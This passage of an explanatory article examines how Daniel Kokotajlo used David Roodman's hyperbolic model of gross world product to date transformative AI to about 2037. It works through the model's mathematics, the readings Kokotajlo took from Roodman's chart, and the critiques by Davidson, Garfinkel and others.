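# Kokotajlo's reading of Roodman's growth model as a timeline for transformative AI

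## What is Roodman's growth model, and why does it predict infinite output?

In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a post asking what a statistical model of world economic history implies about when transformative AI will arrive. He followed the researcher Ajeya Cotra in defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. The model, by David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has a central projection in which world output reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo used a ruler on Roodman's graph to read off a date of about 2037 for transformative AI. He also warned readers not to forecast AI this way, because the model is based only on the long record of growth and includes nothing specific to AI.

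Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled GWP estimates reaching back to 10,000 BCE and beyond and asked what their pattern suggests about the future. This is an outside view, a forecast based on the long-run record of similar cases rather than the details of the present one. The inside view is that world growth this century should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up with rich ones. Roodman wanted to check that forecast, without proposing to replace it. He posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so catalogues now list it as Roodman (2026), but the title page is still dated June 15, 2020, and the data still stop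 at 2019.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays fixed, so that every doubling takes the same time. World output has not grown at a fixed rate. The table gives average growth rates calculated from Roodman's output series, which is in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Period | GWP at start | GWP at end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
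| 10,000 BCE – 1 CE | 1.6 | 78.4 | 0.04% |
| 1 – 1000 | 78.4 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1000 – 1500 | 120 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1500 – 1820 | 274 | 741 | 0.3% |
| 1820 – 1913 | 741 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1913 – 1950 | 2,767 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950 – 1980 | 5,318 | 20,026 | 4.5% |
| 1980 – 2019 | 20,026 | 73,640 | 3.4% |

Apart from the last row, the bigger the economy, the faster it grew. Growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing is called hyperbolic (Roodman writes "superexponential"), and its simplest equation is

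dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP, t is time in years, s sets the general pace, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is s whatever the size of y, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, every doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B.

The solution, for a starting value y₀, is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above zero, the bracket starts positive and shrinks by s·B every year. The exponent outside it is negative, so y rises as the bracket shrinks. At time y₀^(−B)/(s·B), called the explosion date, the bracket reaches zero and y is infinite.

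When B = 1, each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Under exponential growth with the same first doubling time, output would only quadruple in those 100 years. With a smaller positive B, the doubling times shrink more slowly, but they still add up to a finite number of years.

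*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) rejects the division of economic history into an era of stagnation and an era of take-off with different causes. A hyperbolic curve suggests that division because it looks nearly flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. But when B = 1, plotting the curve's reciprocal, 1/y, gives a straight line sloping down to zero, with no natural point where stagnation ends and take-off begins. Real history may not be so smooth, and Roodman found the nineteenth century hard to fit in his own tests.

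### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

The economic case for a positive B rests on technology, meaning know-how. Unlike a plot of land, an idea about ploughing can be used by any number of farmers at once. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double its labour, capital and human capital. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much from any given set of inputs, and output rises to four units a year.

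In the next generation, there is four times as much output to reinvest, so each stock rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling both the ordinary inputs and the technology multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. In the generation after that, each stock rises by 36, from 6 to 42, and output reaches 1,764.

The example closely resembles the equation. Output is always the square of the stocks' common value, and each stock grows by the amount of output. In continuous time, those two rules give dy/dt = 2·y^1.5, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.5. Roodman's estimate of B from twelve thousand years of data is 0.55.

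Standard growth theory avoids the explosion by assumption. In the model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, reinvestment adds to capital, but technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model, which keeps the whole economy growing steadily. Roodman objects that this assumes the result: rich societies clearly spend more on research than poor ones, and once output feeds back into every input, including technology, steady growth almost never results. He simulated such an economy with a large population, primitive technology and little capital. When he set the starting stocks other than population at 0.03117, the economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded, but when he set them at 0.03107, it sank into permanent poverty.

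Roodman accepts the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find as technology advances, but he finds the effect too weak to restore stability. He describes it with a number that is zero if a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount to technology, and negative if each advance makes the next one harder. In his simulated economy, constant output remains unstable as long as this number stays above −9, and he calculates from US data for 1930 to 2015 that it is near −3. The instability persists because the research budget can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. This holds only if the model's other assumptions are right, particularly that higher output keeps raising all the inputs. The best-known earlier use of the equation failed because that assumption did not hold.

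### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the equation to world population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle breed more slowly as they crowd each other. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people differ because they can communicate, so a larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature, improve its living conditions and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares. The fit implies a B of about 1.01, which means that each doubling takes roughly half the time left before population becomes infinite. It put that date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

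The decimal corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of date was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The date has now passed. The formula did well for more than thirty years after publication. For the middle of 1993 it gives 5.56 billion people, compared with 5.52 billion in Roodman's data. It then overshot. By 2016 the formula had population doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026). For 1 July 2026 it gives about 480 billion people. The UN projection for that day is 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83% for the year (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). Even if doomsday is moved to the late end of the error margin, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives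 about 31 billion.

The UN figures come from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, which the United Nations still presented as its flagship population report in September 2026. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963, three years after the doomsday paper appeared (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). The UN expects the population itself to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

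Cohen's explanation for the failure is that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper closes by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold families at a little over two children. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that self-regulation was the real subject. Still, the episode counts against extrapolating a hyperbola, because the curve matched two thousand years of data and three further decades that were not available when it was fitted, then failed because people's behaviour changed in a way the equation had no term for.

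Roodman knew this history. He modelled GWP rather than population because he thinks output is a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He also notes that output growth has slowed less than population growth.

### Adding chance to history

Von Foerster's curve is a single smooth line, and the real record has the fall of Rome and the Black Death in it. Roodman's main technical step was to put randomness inside the equation itself:

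dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the one already described. The second, with δ below zero, represents depreciation, as machines wear out and skills fade. In the last term, dW is the step of a continuous random walk, which adds a new shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes the level of GWP and, through the scale effect, how fast it grows afterwards, so an early plague can delay the take-off by centuries.

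The recorded past is then one of many paths that the same equation could have produced. Roodman calls the simulated paths "rollouts". Of twenty that he started at the gross world product of 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. The median date for reaching infinity, for paths starting that far back, is 1527 CE.

Roodman uses the square root for mathematical convenience. With the shocks in that form, replacing Y by X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that William Feller solved in 1951 and that was later used in finance. X falls as GWP rises, and infinite GWP corresponds to X = 0, which a random path can reach. The solution gives the exact probability of any future GWP from any starting level. Roodman could therefore fit the model by maximum likelihood, finding the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded figures most probable. He acknowledges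 that shocks chosen for mathematical convenience may misstate how random history has been.

Roodman's preferred data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. After 1950 he keeps one figure per decade, plus 2019. The full series has 36 figures, which give 35 observations because the model predicts each figure from the one before it. The early numbers are rough. Most of the population estimates before 1500 come from a single atlas, and Roodman had to interpolate income per person for most dates in that period. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

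The fit puts B at 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049, so exponential growth (B = 0) is far outside the margin of error. Each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by about 1.47, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, and if later doublings shortened at that rate, GWP would become infinite around 2060. The fitted model predicts an earlier date because growth in recent decades has been slower than the model implies for an economy of this size. Starting from the GWP of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years.

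Even with shocks, which Roodman had hoped would soften the result by letting the world escape the explosion, the chance that a path starting from 2019 never explodes is about 10^−69. The chance is so small because, at the fitted values, depreciation outweighs growth only when GWP is below roughly $70 million, and GWP is now about a million times that.

None of these margins accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The standard error of 8 years, or about 16 years either way at 95% confidence, measures how precisely the data determine the median date if the model is true. The 10^−69 figure also assumes the model is true. It is best read as a fact about the equation, in which output is almost certain to become infinite once B is positive and the economy is large.

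### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not predict it. On the smooth curve he drew through the data, GWP reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, over 400 times the 2019 figure, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. He takes such numbers as a sign that the model is outside the range where it works and that something it leaves out has begun to matter.

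The model neglects the time it takes to adopt innovations. Its equation has them arriving in infinitely many tiny steps and spreading instantly around the globe. The worked example with output of 1, 4 and 36 never reaches infinity because it moves in whole generations, but its numbers soon become enormous, so delay alone would still permit a very large acceleration. Roodman thinks that if the long pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will come again, and that "the most plausible channel" for it is AI. Machines that could make and carry out plans as well as people do would open up new kinds of production. His judgement about AI doesn't come from the model, since none of its four parameters refers to AI or any other technology.

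The economy also needs energy and natural resources. Roodman added a stock of resources to his simulated economy that replenished slowly and that production depleted. Output took off as before, but then the resources plunged and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, because people in the simulation keep depleting the stock at the same rate per unit of output however bad things get, while real people might switch to cleaner energy. Pandemics, nuclear winter or a disaster caused by AI could also end the growth.

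Roodman reads the infinite output as evidence of instability. A system whose growth rate rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, so gross world product (GWP) "might someday spike or plunge", or do some of both. This claim is much less specific than a date, and Roodman puts more weight on it than on 2047.

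## How did Kokotajlo turn the growth curve into a date for transformative AI?

Roodman's model forecasts only world output, so Kokotajlo needed a definition of transformative AI (TAI) in terms of output. He took it from *Draft report on AI timelines* (September 2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra counts software as transformative if it would speed up world growth tenfold once people used it wherever that was profitable.

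The tenfold figure comes from the Industrial Revolution. By Cotra's estimates, world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so TAI would have to raise that to 20–30%. Cotra infers that if TAI is developed in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. Growth of 20% a year is just enough, since it would multiply the economy by about 2.07 in four years.

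Cotra gave a slightly stricter definition in Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). An economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half, which means growth of about 32% a year. She said the definition leaves open what the software looks like because Open Philanthropy wanted to identify an effect on the world without first settling whether one program or many would cause it, or whether a machine could love. She acknowledged that this made the definition less concrete. It also made Kokotajlo's exercise possible, because a growth curve can show when growth reaches a given rate even if it contains no information about AI.

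### The ruler readings

In *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (2020), Kokotajlo worked from a chart of simulated gross world product (GWP). Roodman had run his model 10,000 times from the GWP of 2019, varying the parameters slightly each time to reflect the uncertainty in his fit. A black line marks the median path, with half the simulations above it and half below in each year. Each grey band around it contains 5% of the simulations. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of output.

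Kokotajlo first estimated that the median path reaches ten times the GWP of 2019 in about 2040, give or take a year. He then measured the path's climb from 2037 to 2040 and found that it was one-ninth of the distance from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on the vertical scale. That distance is three orders of magnitude, so the climb is a third of an order of magnitude. This means GWP grows by a factor of 2.15, or roughly doubles, over those years.

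Gross world product on the median path therefore doubles in the three years after 2037. That is faster than Cotra's threshold of doubling in four years, so Kokotajlo dated transformative AI to about 2037. He repeated the date the next month in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), but added that Roodman would probably agree that nobody should use these projections to forecast transformative AI.

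Cotra's definition is about the rate of growth, so tenfold output has no role in it. Kokotajlo used tenfold output only as a point on the path to measure from. He checked that the doubling ending at that point took less than four years, but he didn't look for the earliest doubling that did.

He used the grey bands to estimate the chance of an earlier date. By his reading, about 20% of the simulations had reached near-infinite GWP by 2040, and about 10% by 2037. On the median path, TAI came ten years before infinite output, so he made these dates ten years earlier too. This gave a 20% chance of TAI by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027. He warned that he was perhaps extrapolating too hastily.

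A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked what the chart's second black line was. It has its own grey bands, starts at the bottom left and shoots up to infinity around 1950. Another commenter explained that Roodman had also run the model from the start of his data, so that people could compare real history with what the model would have predicted. (The median date of 1527 for those early paths comes from the best-fit parameters alone, while the chart varies the parameters.) A third commenter found the post hard to follow without a recap of the model and asked for one. Kokotajlo replied that he had higher priorities but would lean towards including recaps in future. The discussion ended there, and the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum has no comments.

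### Do the readings hold up?

A short calculation, which appears in neither Kokotajlo's post nor Roodman's paper, can check the ruler. A smooth hyperbola that passes through the GWP of 2019 and reaches infinity in 2047 is a good stand-in for the median path:

GWP = 73.6 × ((2047 − year)/28)^(−1/0.552) trillion dollars

The 28 is the number of years from 2019 to 2047, and 0.552 is Roodman's estimate of the scale effect B. For 2037 the formula gives $475 trillion. Roodman's separate trend line through the historical data reaches about $500 trillion that year, so the approximation is close enough for this purpose.

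On this curve, GWP reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2039, which is within Kokotajlo's one-year margin. The doubling that ends then starts in mid-2035 and takes 3.7 years, longer than the three years he measured. But his date for three-year doublings is nearly right. Each doubling takes about 32% of the time left before the explosion date, because 1 − 2^(−0.552) is 0.318. A three-year doubling therefore starts 3/0.318, or 9.4, years before the explosion date, in the second half of 2037.

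Measuring with a ruler was accurate enough. The table shows that the choice of what to measure affects the date more than the ruler's imprecision does. Each date in the table is when the doubling, or the year of growth, begins on the smooth curve.

| Reading of "ten times faster" | Date |
|---|---|
| GWP doubles in four years (Cotra's corollary) | 2034.4 |
| GWP grows by 20% in a year | 2036.6 |
| GWP doubles in three years (Kokotajlo's measurement) | 2037.6 |
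| GWP doubles in two and a half years (Cotra's interview) | 2039.1 |
| GWP grows by 30% in a year | 2039.6 |
| GWP grows ten times as fast as the curve itself does in 2019 | 2044.2 |

Taken literally, Cotra's corollary puts TAI in 2034, three years before Kokotajlo's date. The corollary requires only the lowest growth rate that her definition allows, and a range of 20–30% a year extends well above that. An economy doubles in 3.8 years at 20% growth and in 2.6 years at 30%.

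The last row shows a different ambiguity, about which growth rate to multiply by ten. The growth rate on a hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left, so growth becomes ten times faster when the remaining time falls from 28 years to 2.8. But the curve is already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the real rate. Ten times that is about 65%, far more than the 20–30% Cotra had in mind, which is the better target.

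In his Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson also takes Cotra's definition to mean growth of 20–30% a year, and he reserves "explosive growth" for anything above 30%. When he ran Roodman's model, the median date for the first year of 30% growth was 2043, nine years later than the date given by the literal reading of the corollary. Raising the threshold to 30% accounts for about five of those years, since the smooth curve reaches 30% in late 2039. The rest must come from differences between his simulations and the smooth curve.

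Kokotajlo's 2037 is a fair summary of this range. But even if the model is right, the same definition can give any date from 2034 to 2043.

### Moving the early dates back

The 2030 and 2027 estimates depend on the probabilities Kokotajlo read from the grey bands and the ten years he subtracted.

Roodman gives a formula for the chance that GWP has become infinite by a given date. With the parameters fixed at their best-fit values, that chance reaches 10% in about 2040 and 20% in about 2042. Kokotajlo's readings from the chart, 2037 and 2040, are three and two years earlier. They should be earlier, because the chart also varies the parameters, which spreads the explosion dates more widely.

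Subtracting the same ten years from every date turns out to be reasonable. On a smooth hyperbola, the gap between the start of a doubling that takes D years and the explosion date is

gap = D / (1 − 2^(−B))

The formula contains no starting level of GWP and no explosion date, so if B is 0.552, three-year doublings begin 9.4 years before the explosion, whether it comes in 2037 or 2067. But a path that explodes early has usually had favorable random shocks in its last decade as well as before it, so the time from the start of three-year doublings to the explosion is shorter than average. With the parameters fixed, this makes the early dates only about half a year later.

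The gap changes with B. It is 11.1 years when B is 0.454, two standard errors below Roodman's estimate, and 8.3 years when B is 0.650, two standard errors above. Simulations that explode early probably have higher values of B. When Roodman tested the effect of possible errors in the ancient data, one adjustment raised B to 0.616 and brought the median explosion forward to 2043, while the opposite adjustment lowered B to 0.492 and delayed it to 2050. If the early simulations tend to have a high B, Kokotajlo subtracted slightly too much, and the 20% and 10% dates should be nearer 2031 and 2028.

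The step he worried about introduces an error of a year or two. The four-year corollary would matter more because it lengthens the gap to 12.6 years, which would move the 20% date to 2027 and the 10% date to 2024.

### From faster growth to AI

All of these dates are for an acceleration in growth. To treat them as dates for TAI, Kokotajlo also had to assume that AI, and nothing else, causes the acceleration. He doesn't state this assumption, and Roodman's model can't support it because it has no term for any technology. If something else made the world economy double in three years, Roodman's forecast would come true without TAI.

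No other technology is as obvious a candidate as AI for raising world growth to 20% a year within a few decades, which supports the premise. Roodman agrees, though this is a judgement about technology, not a result of the model. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI would be the cause should roughly halve the probabilities Kokotajlo read from the chart. The chance of TAI by 2037 would then be about 25%, so 2037 would no longer be the median date.

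Kokotajlo treats the date when GWP starts doubling every three or four years as the arrival of TAI. He also assumes, in effect, that there is no delay between the two. Cotra's definition concerns what software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, but companies take time to adopt new tools, build factories and retrain staff, and governments may restrict what they can do. TAI could therefore exist for some years before growth speeds up this much, in which case the growth curve would give too late a date for its arrival. However, Kokotajlo thought the date that matters for planning could come several years before or after TAI in Cotra's sense.

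### Why he did it

Kokotajlo made the calculation out of curiosity, but in the post he sees one use for Roodman's model. He thinks it answers people who dismiss TAI as unprecedented, as inconsistent with historical trends, or as deserving a very low probability before anyone looks at the evidence about AI.

The objection has some force, because the world economy has never grown by 20–30% a year and most economists don't expect it to. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. However, the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000, with no information about earlier growth or what advanced AI might do.

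Over the longer record, the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice, the second time within a few hundred years, and Roodman's model projects another such rise within decades. History therefore doesn't rule out another acceleration. The steady growth of rich countries since about 1900 is good evidence that the pattern of acceleration has ended, but a sceptic who argues this has to defend an explanation of why it ended. After a much longer investigation, Davidson similarly concluded that economic considerations don't provide a good reason to dismiss the possibility of TAI this century.

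This use of the model doesn't require the date to be accurate. A projected date of 2060 instead of 2037 would work just as well against the objection that such an acceleration would be unprecedented. This use also leaves open most of the question of whether TAI is coming, because it shows only that history doesn't rule TAI out.

For an actual forecast, Kokotajlo preferred Cotra's model because it uses more relevant information. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a single AI model that would transform the economy if people deployed many copies of it, and then estimated when someone could afford it. She started from the human brain, which she assumed performs about 10^15 operations a second. She told Filan her central guess was that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to perform about ten times as many operations a second. Three of her six methods extrapolated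 from the model's size to the computation needed to train it, and gave totals from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

Cotra's inputs are at least about AI, but they are very uncertain. Her estimates for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and she thought people should remain very unsure about the date after reading her report. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gives the results of her 2020 model as roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

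The growth curve gives much earlier dates than Cotra's model, with a nearly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 if AI causes the acceleration. The median dates are 13 years apart, but the real disagreement is probably larger. Cotra's 2050 is when someone could afford to train the software, whereas the growth curve's 2037 is when output starts doubling every three years. Any delay between training the software and its effects on the economy would push the acceleration implied by Cotra's model beyond 2050.

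## How far can the model's dates be trusted?

Kokotajlo distrusted the 2037 date mainly because of the model's track record. Near the end of *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, he listed the explosion dates the model gives when it is given data only up to earlier years.

| Last year of data | Wait in years | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 89 | 2029 |
| 1950 | 95 | 2045 |
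| 1960 | 60 | 2020 |
| 1970 | 40 | 2010 |
| 1980 | 34 | 2014 |
| 1990 | 32 | 2022 |
| 2000 | 31 | 2031 |
| 2010 | 28 | 2038 |
| 2019 | 28 | 2047 |

Four of these dates have already passed. With data up to 1970, the model's median date for infinite output was 2010, when GWP was $53.7 trillion. A median date can pass without refuting the model, since half of the simulated paths reach infinite output later, but all four dates were too early.

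Kokotajlo compared the pattern to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the wait shortened from 40 years in 1970 to 28 in 2019. But it shortened by only six years after 1980, and at that pace the explosion would still be about 180 years away. In the two decades before 1970, fast postwar growth had moved the predicted date earlier, from 2045 to 2010. The forecast depends heavily on recent growth, even though the data cover twelve thousand years.

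Kokotajlo speculated that anyone who wants to use the model without taking it literally should move the median well past 2037 and widen the spread considerably. The world is in a period of slower growth than the model predicts. This will probably continue, and the explosion date will keep moving later, but growth could switch to a faster period at any moment, and TAI would then be imminent. In a later edit, he added that TAI could itself cause the switch.

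### Runs of fast and slow growth

Roodman's equation contains no such periods. Each random shock is independent of the one before, so an unlucky decade does not make the next one more likely to be unlucky. To test this, Roodman took 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. For each one, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward and noted where actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the simulated range, in no particular order.

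Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated by Roodman's model. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model for those years already included some of the acceleration. If the results were independent, three given dates in a row would all land above the 90th percentile one time in a thousand. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

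The preferred fit to the whole series has the same fault. The percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass a standard test, though Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. They fail a second test, which checks whether neighbouring percentiles are unrelated. Chance alone would produce a relationship this strong less than 1% of the time.

This supports both of Kokotajlo's adjustments. If slow growth tends to persist, the next decade is more likely to fall short of the model's forecast than to exceed it, which is a reason to move the median later. If fast growth also persists once it starts, the spread should be wider than a model with independent shocks implies. The tests don't show how large either adjustment should be.

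### Other data, other dates

The choice of data matters at least as much. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. The last column below is based on the rule that four-year doublings begin 4/(1 − 2^(−B)) years before the explosion.

| Data | B | Explosion date | Four-year doublings begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.630 | 2041 | 2030 |
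| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 | 2034 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.429 | 2073 | 2057 |

Adding the yearly figures to the preferred data delays the explosion by 26 years. Roodman leaves them out because output swings above and below its trend from year to year. In a fit to yearly data, the return from a high point can look like evidence that a large economy grows more slowly, which biases B downwards. Both fits with yearly data also fail both of his tests. He drops the three figures from before 10,000 BCE because they are especially uncertain and because a series that included them would span the birth of language, which probably changed how quickly ideas spread. In the fit to all the data since 1 million BCE, 98% of paths never take off.

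These are good reasons, but he describes his preference for the second row as mild, and the standard error of 8 years around 2047 doesn't account for the choice of data series. Four-year doublings could begin in 2030 or 2057, depending on which defensible series one uses.

Other changes to the data also move the date. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000 and used the economist J. Bradford De Long's GWP estimates instead of his own, the predicted explosion moved from 2031 to 2022. When he fitted the same equation to population alone, the median date was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For income per person in France, which he used to represent the world's leading economies, it was 2065, with a standard error of 43 years.

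### One curve or several

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted in 2020 that the ancient population figures were good enough to fit a curve to. He argued that most population estimates before 1800 are guesses, and that even in the 1970s, scholars' estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he fitted a growth equation to world population up to 1700, the range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means plain exponential growth, so the data were compatible with such growth until just before industrialisation. He didn't rely on this result, because the same poor data couldn't rule out acceleration either.

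Roodman filled the gaps in his series for income per person before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his figure falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, even though historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer during that century.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that the acceleration is too large for such errors to explain. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have multiplied by about 13,000 over the previous ten thousand years, but in Roodman's series it multiplied by 49. Christiano also pointed out that the evidence for acceleration before modern times depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE, which is uncertain. If that figure is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much closer to Roodman's 49.

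Garfinkel also doubted that a single process drove growth throughout history. Foragers, farmers and industrial societies seemed to him to grow for different reasons. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, while farmers cleared land and bred better crops, and industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. On this view, history contains a few separate jumps between kinds of economy. He considered this about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

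Roodman accepted much of this. He said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of them are over. His tests had already shown that the Industrial Revolution was more than noise around a smooth trend. But he thought Garfinkel's question, whether the growth rate had been proportional to output (B = 1), was too narrow, because any B above zero leads to infinity. He also objected that critics who say one curve fits better than another rarely specify how the errors should behave, which is necessary to measure how much better it fits.

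An explosion is no less likely if growth comes in episodes. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a sequence of exponential phases, each faster than the last, and extrapolated that the economy might double in days or weeks in the next phase. But the difference is serious for Kokotajlo's timeline. A hyperbola has a definite explosion date, but if growth comes in jumps, the date depends on when the next jump starts, and two or three past jumps are very little data for estimating that.

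### More output, but not more people

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offered an explanation for why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year, which Davidson explains as a balance between a growing number of researchers and ideas that are getting harder to find.

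Davidson at first favoured Roodman's model over standard forecasts because these seemed merely to assume steady growth. He changed his mind when he found that models built on this balance could account for both the early acceleration and the later steadiness. He concluded that Roodman's model differs mainly in its assumption that more output still brings more people.

AI could make something like that assumption true again. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. Davidson thinks growth would then probably accelerate as it did before 1880. But Roodman's model can't predict when advanced AI will arrive, because a date of 2037 for TAI assumes that this feedback has been operating since 2019, even though it might start only when AI arrives. This is the most damaging objection to Kokotajlo's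 exercise, and better data would not remove it.

Davidson criticised the argument that the long record of growth suggests 30% growth soon, that only AI could cause it, and that TAI is therefore probably coming soon. He attributed this argument only to "some people" and did not name Kokotajlo. He also pointed out that it would have misled people for decades, as the predicted date kept receding.

His other objection is that the model starts from too high a growth rate. It infers growth from the size of the economy and does not separately account for how fast the economy has been growing. Even after fitting the data to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 is 7%, while the leading economies were growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 would bring it to 24%, within Cotra's range for TAI. The model therefore skips half the doublings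 needed, and these are the slower half because each doubling takes less time than the last.

When Davidson made the model start from 2% growth, the median date for the first year of 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5% moved it to about 2075. The smooth hyperbola gives similar dates. If growth is cut to two-sevenths of its modelled rate at every level of output, the explosion takes 98 years instead of 28, and growth reaches 30% about seven years before it, in 2110. If the rate is halved, growth reaches 30% in 2068.

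The later date is the less fair comparison because 2% is the figure for leading economies, while Roodman modelled the whole world, which had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. Someone who thinks poorer countries will soon finish catching up might still prefer 2%. With either growth rate, correcting one visible error in the forecast for the next year delays the model's date by at least three decades.

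Davidson didn't think these adjustments made the model better, and they may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. He acknowledged that Roodman's one-variable equation doesn't include population, and that hyperbolic growth is possible with a constant population, but only with more extreme parameter values that fit the past century badly. He also set aside AI-specific reasons to expect an earlier and more sudden acceleration. He still considered the model a useful sign that growth could accelerate dramatically.

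A commenter challenged the theory itself. By the commenter's figure, the population had grown about fourfold since 1880, yet growth rates were nowhere near four times as high. The commenter asked why more AI systems would speed up growth if more people hadn't. Davidson answered that when ideas get harder to find, a growing population is needed just to keep growth steady. Acceleration requires a loop in which more researchers raise output and the extra output makes the population of researchers grow faster and faster. The second step was missing in the last century.

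The commenter also wondered whether official statistics miss so much of the value of new products, such as the iPhone, that growth really has been accelerating. Davidson thought the corrections economists have tried are far too small to make the data fit the model, and that statistics for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same defect. De Long had added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for this. Roodman chose not to because goods had also improved before 1800, by an amount he couldn't measure.

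Roodman counters that no equally simple theory explains steady growth. If a growing population sustains it, American growth should have slowed, since population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Yet income per person has grown very steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year. He concludes that the steady period could be a century-long pause in the acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

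One reply is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population while the share of people working in research rises. That share can't rise forever, and Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible, along with explosive growth. Roodman's point weakens confidence in the standard forecast of steady growth, but it doesn't restore confidence in 2047, because the length of the pause is unknown.

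### The years since 2019

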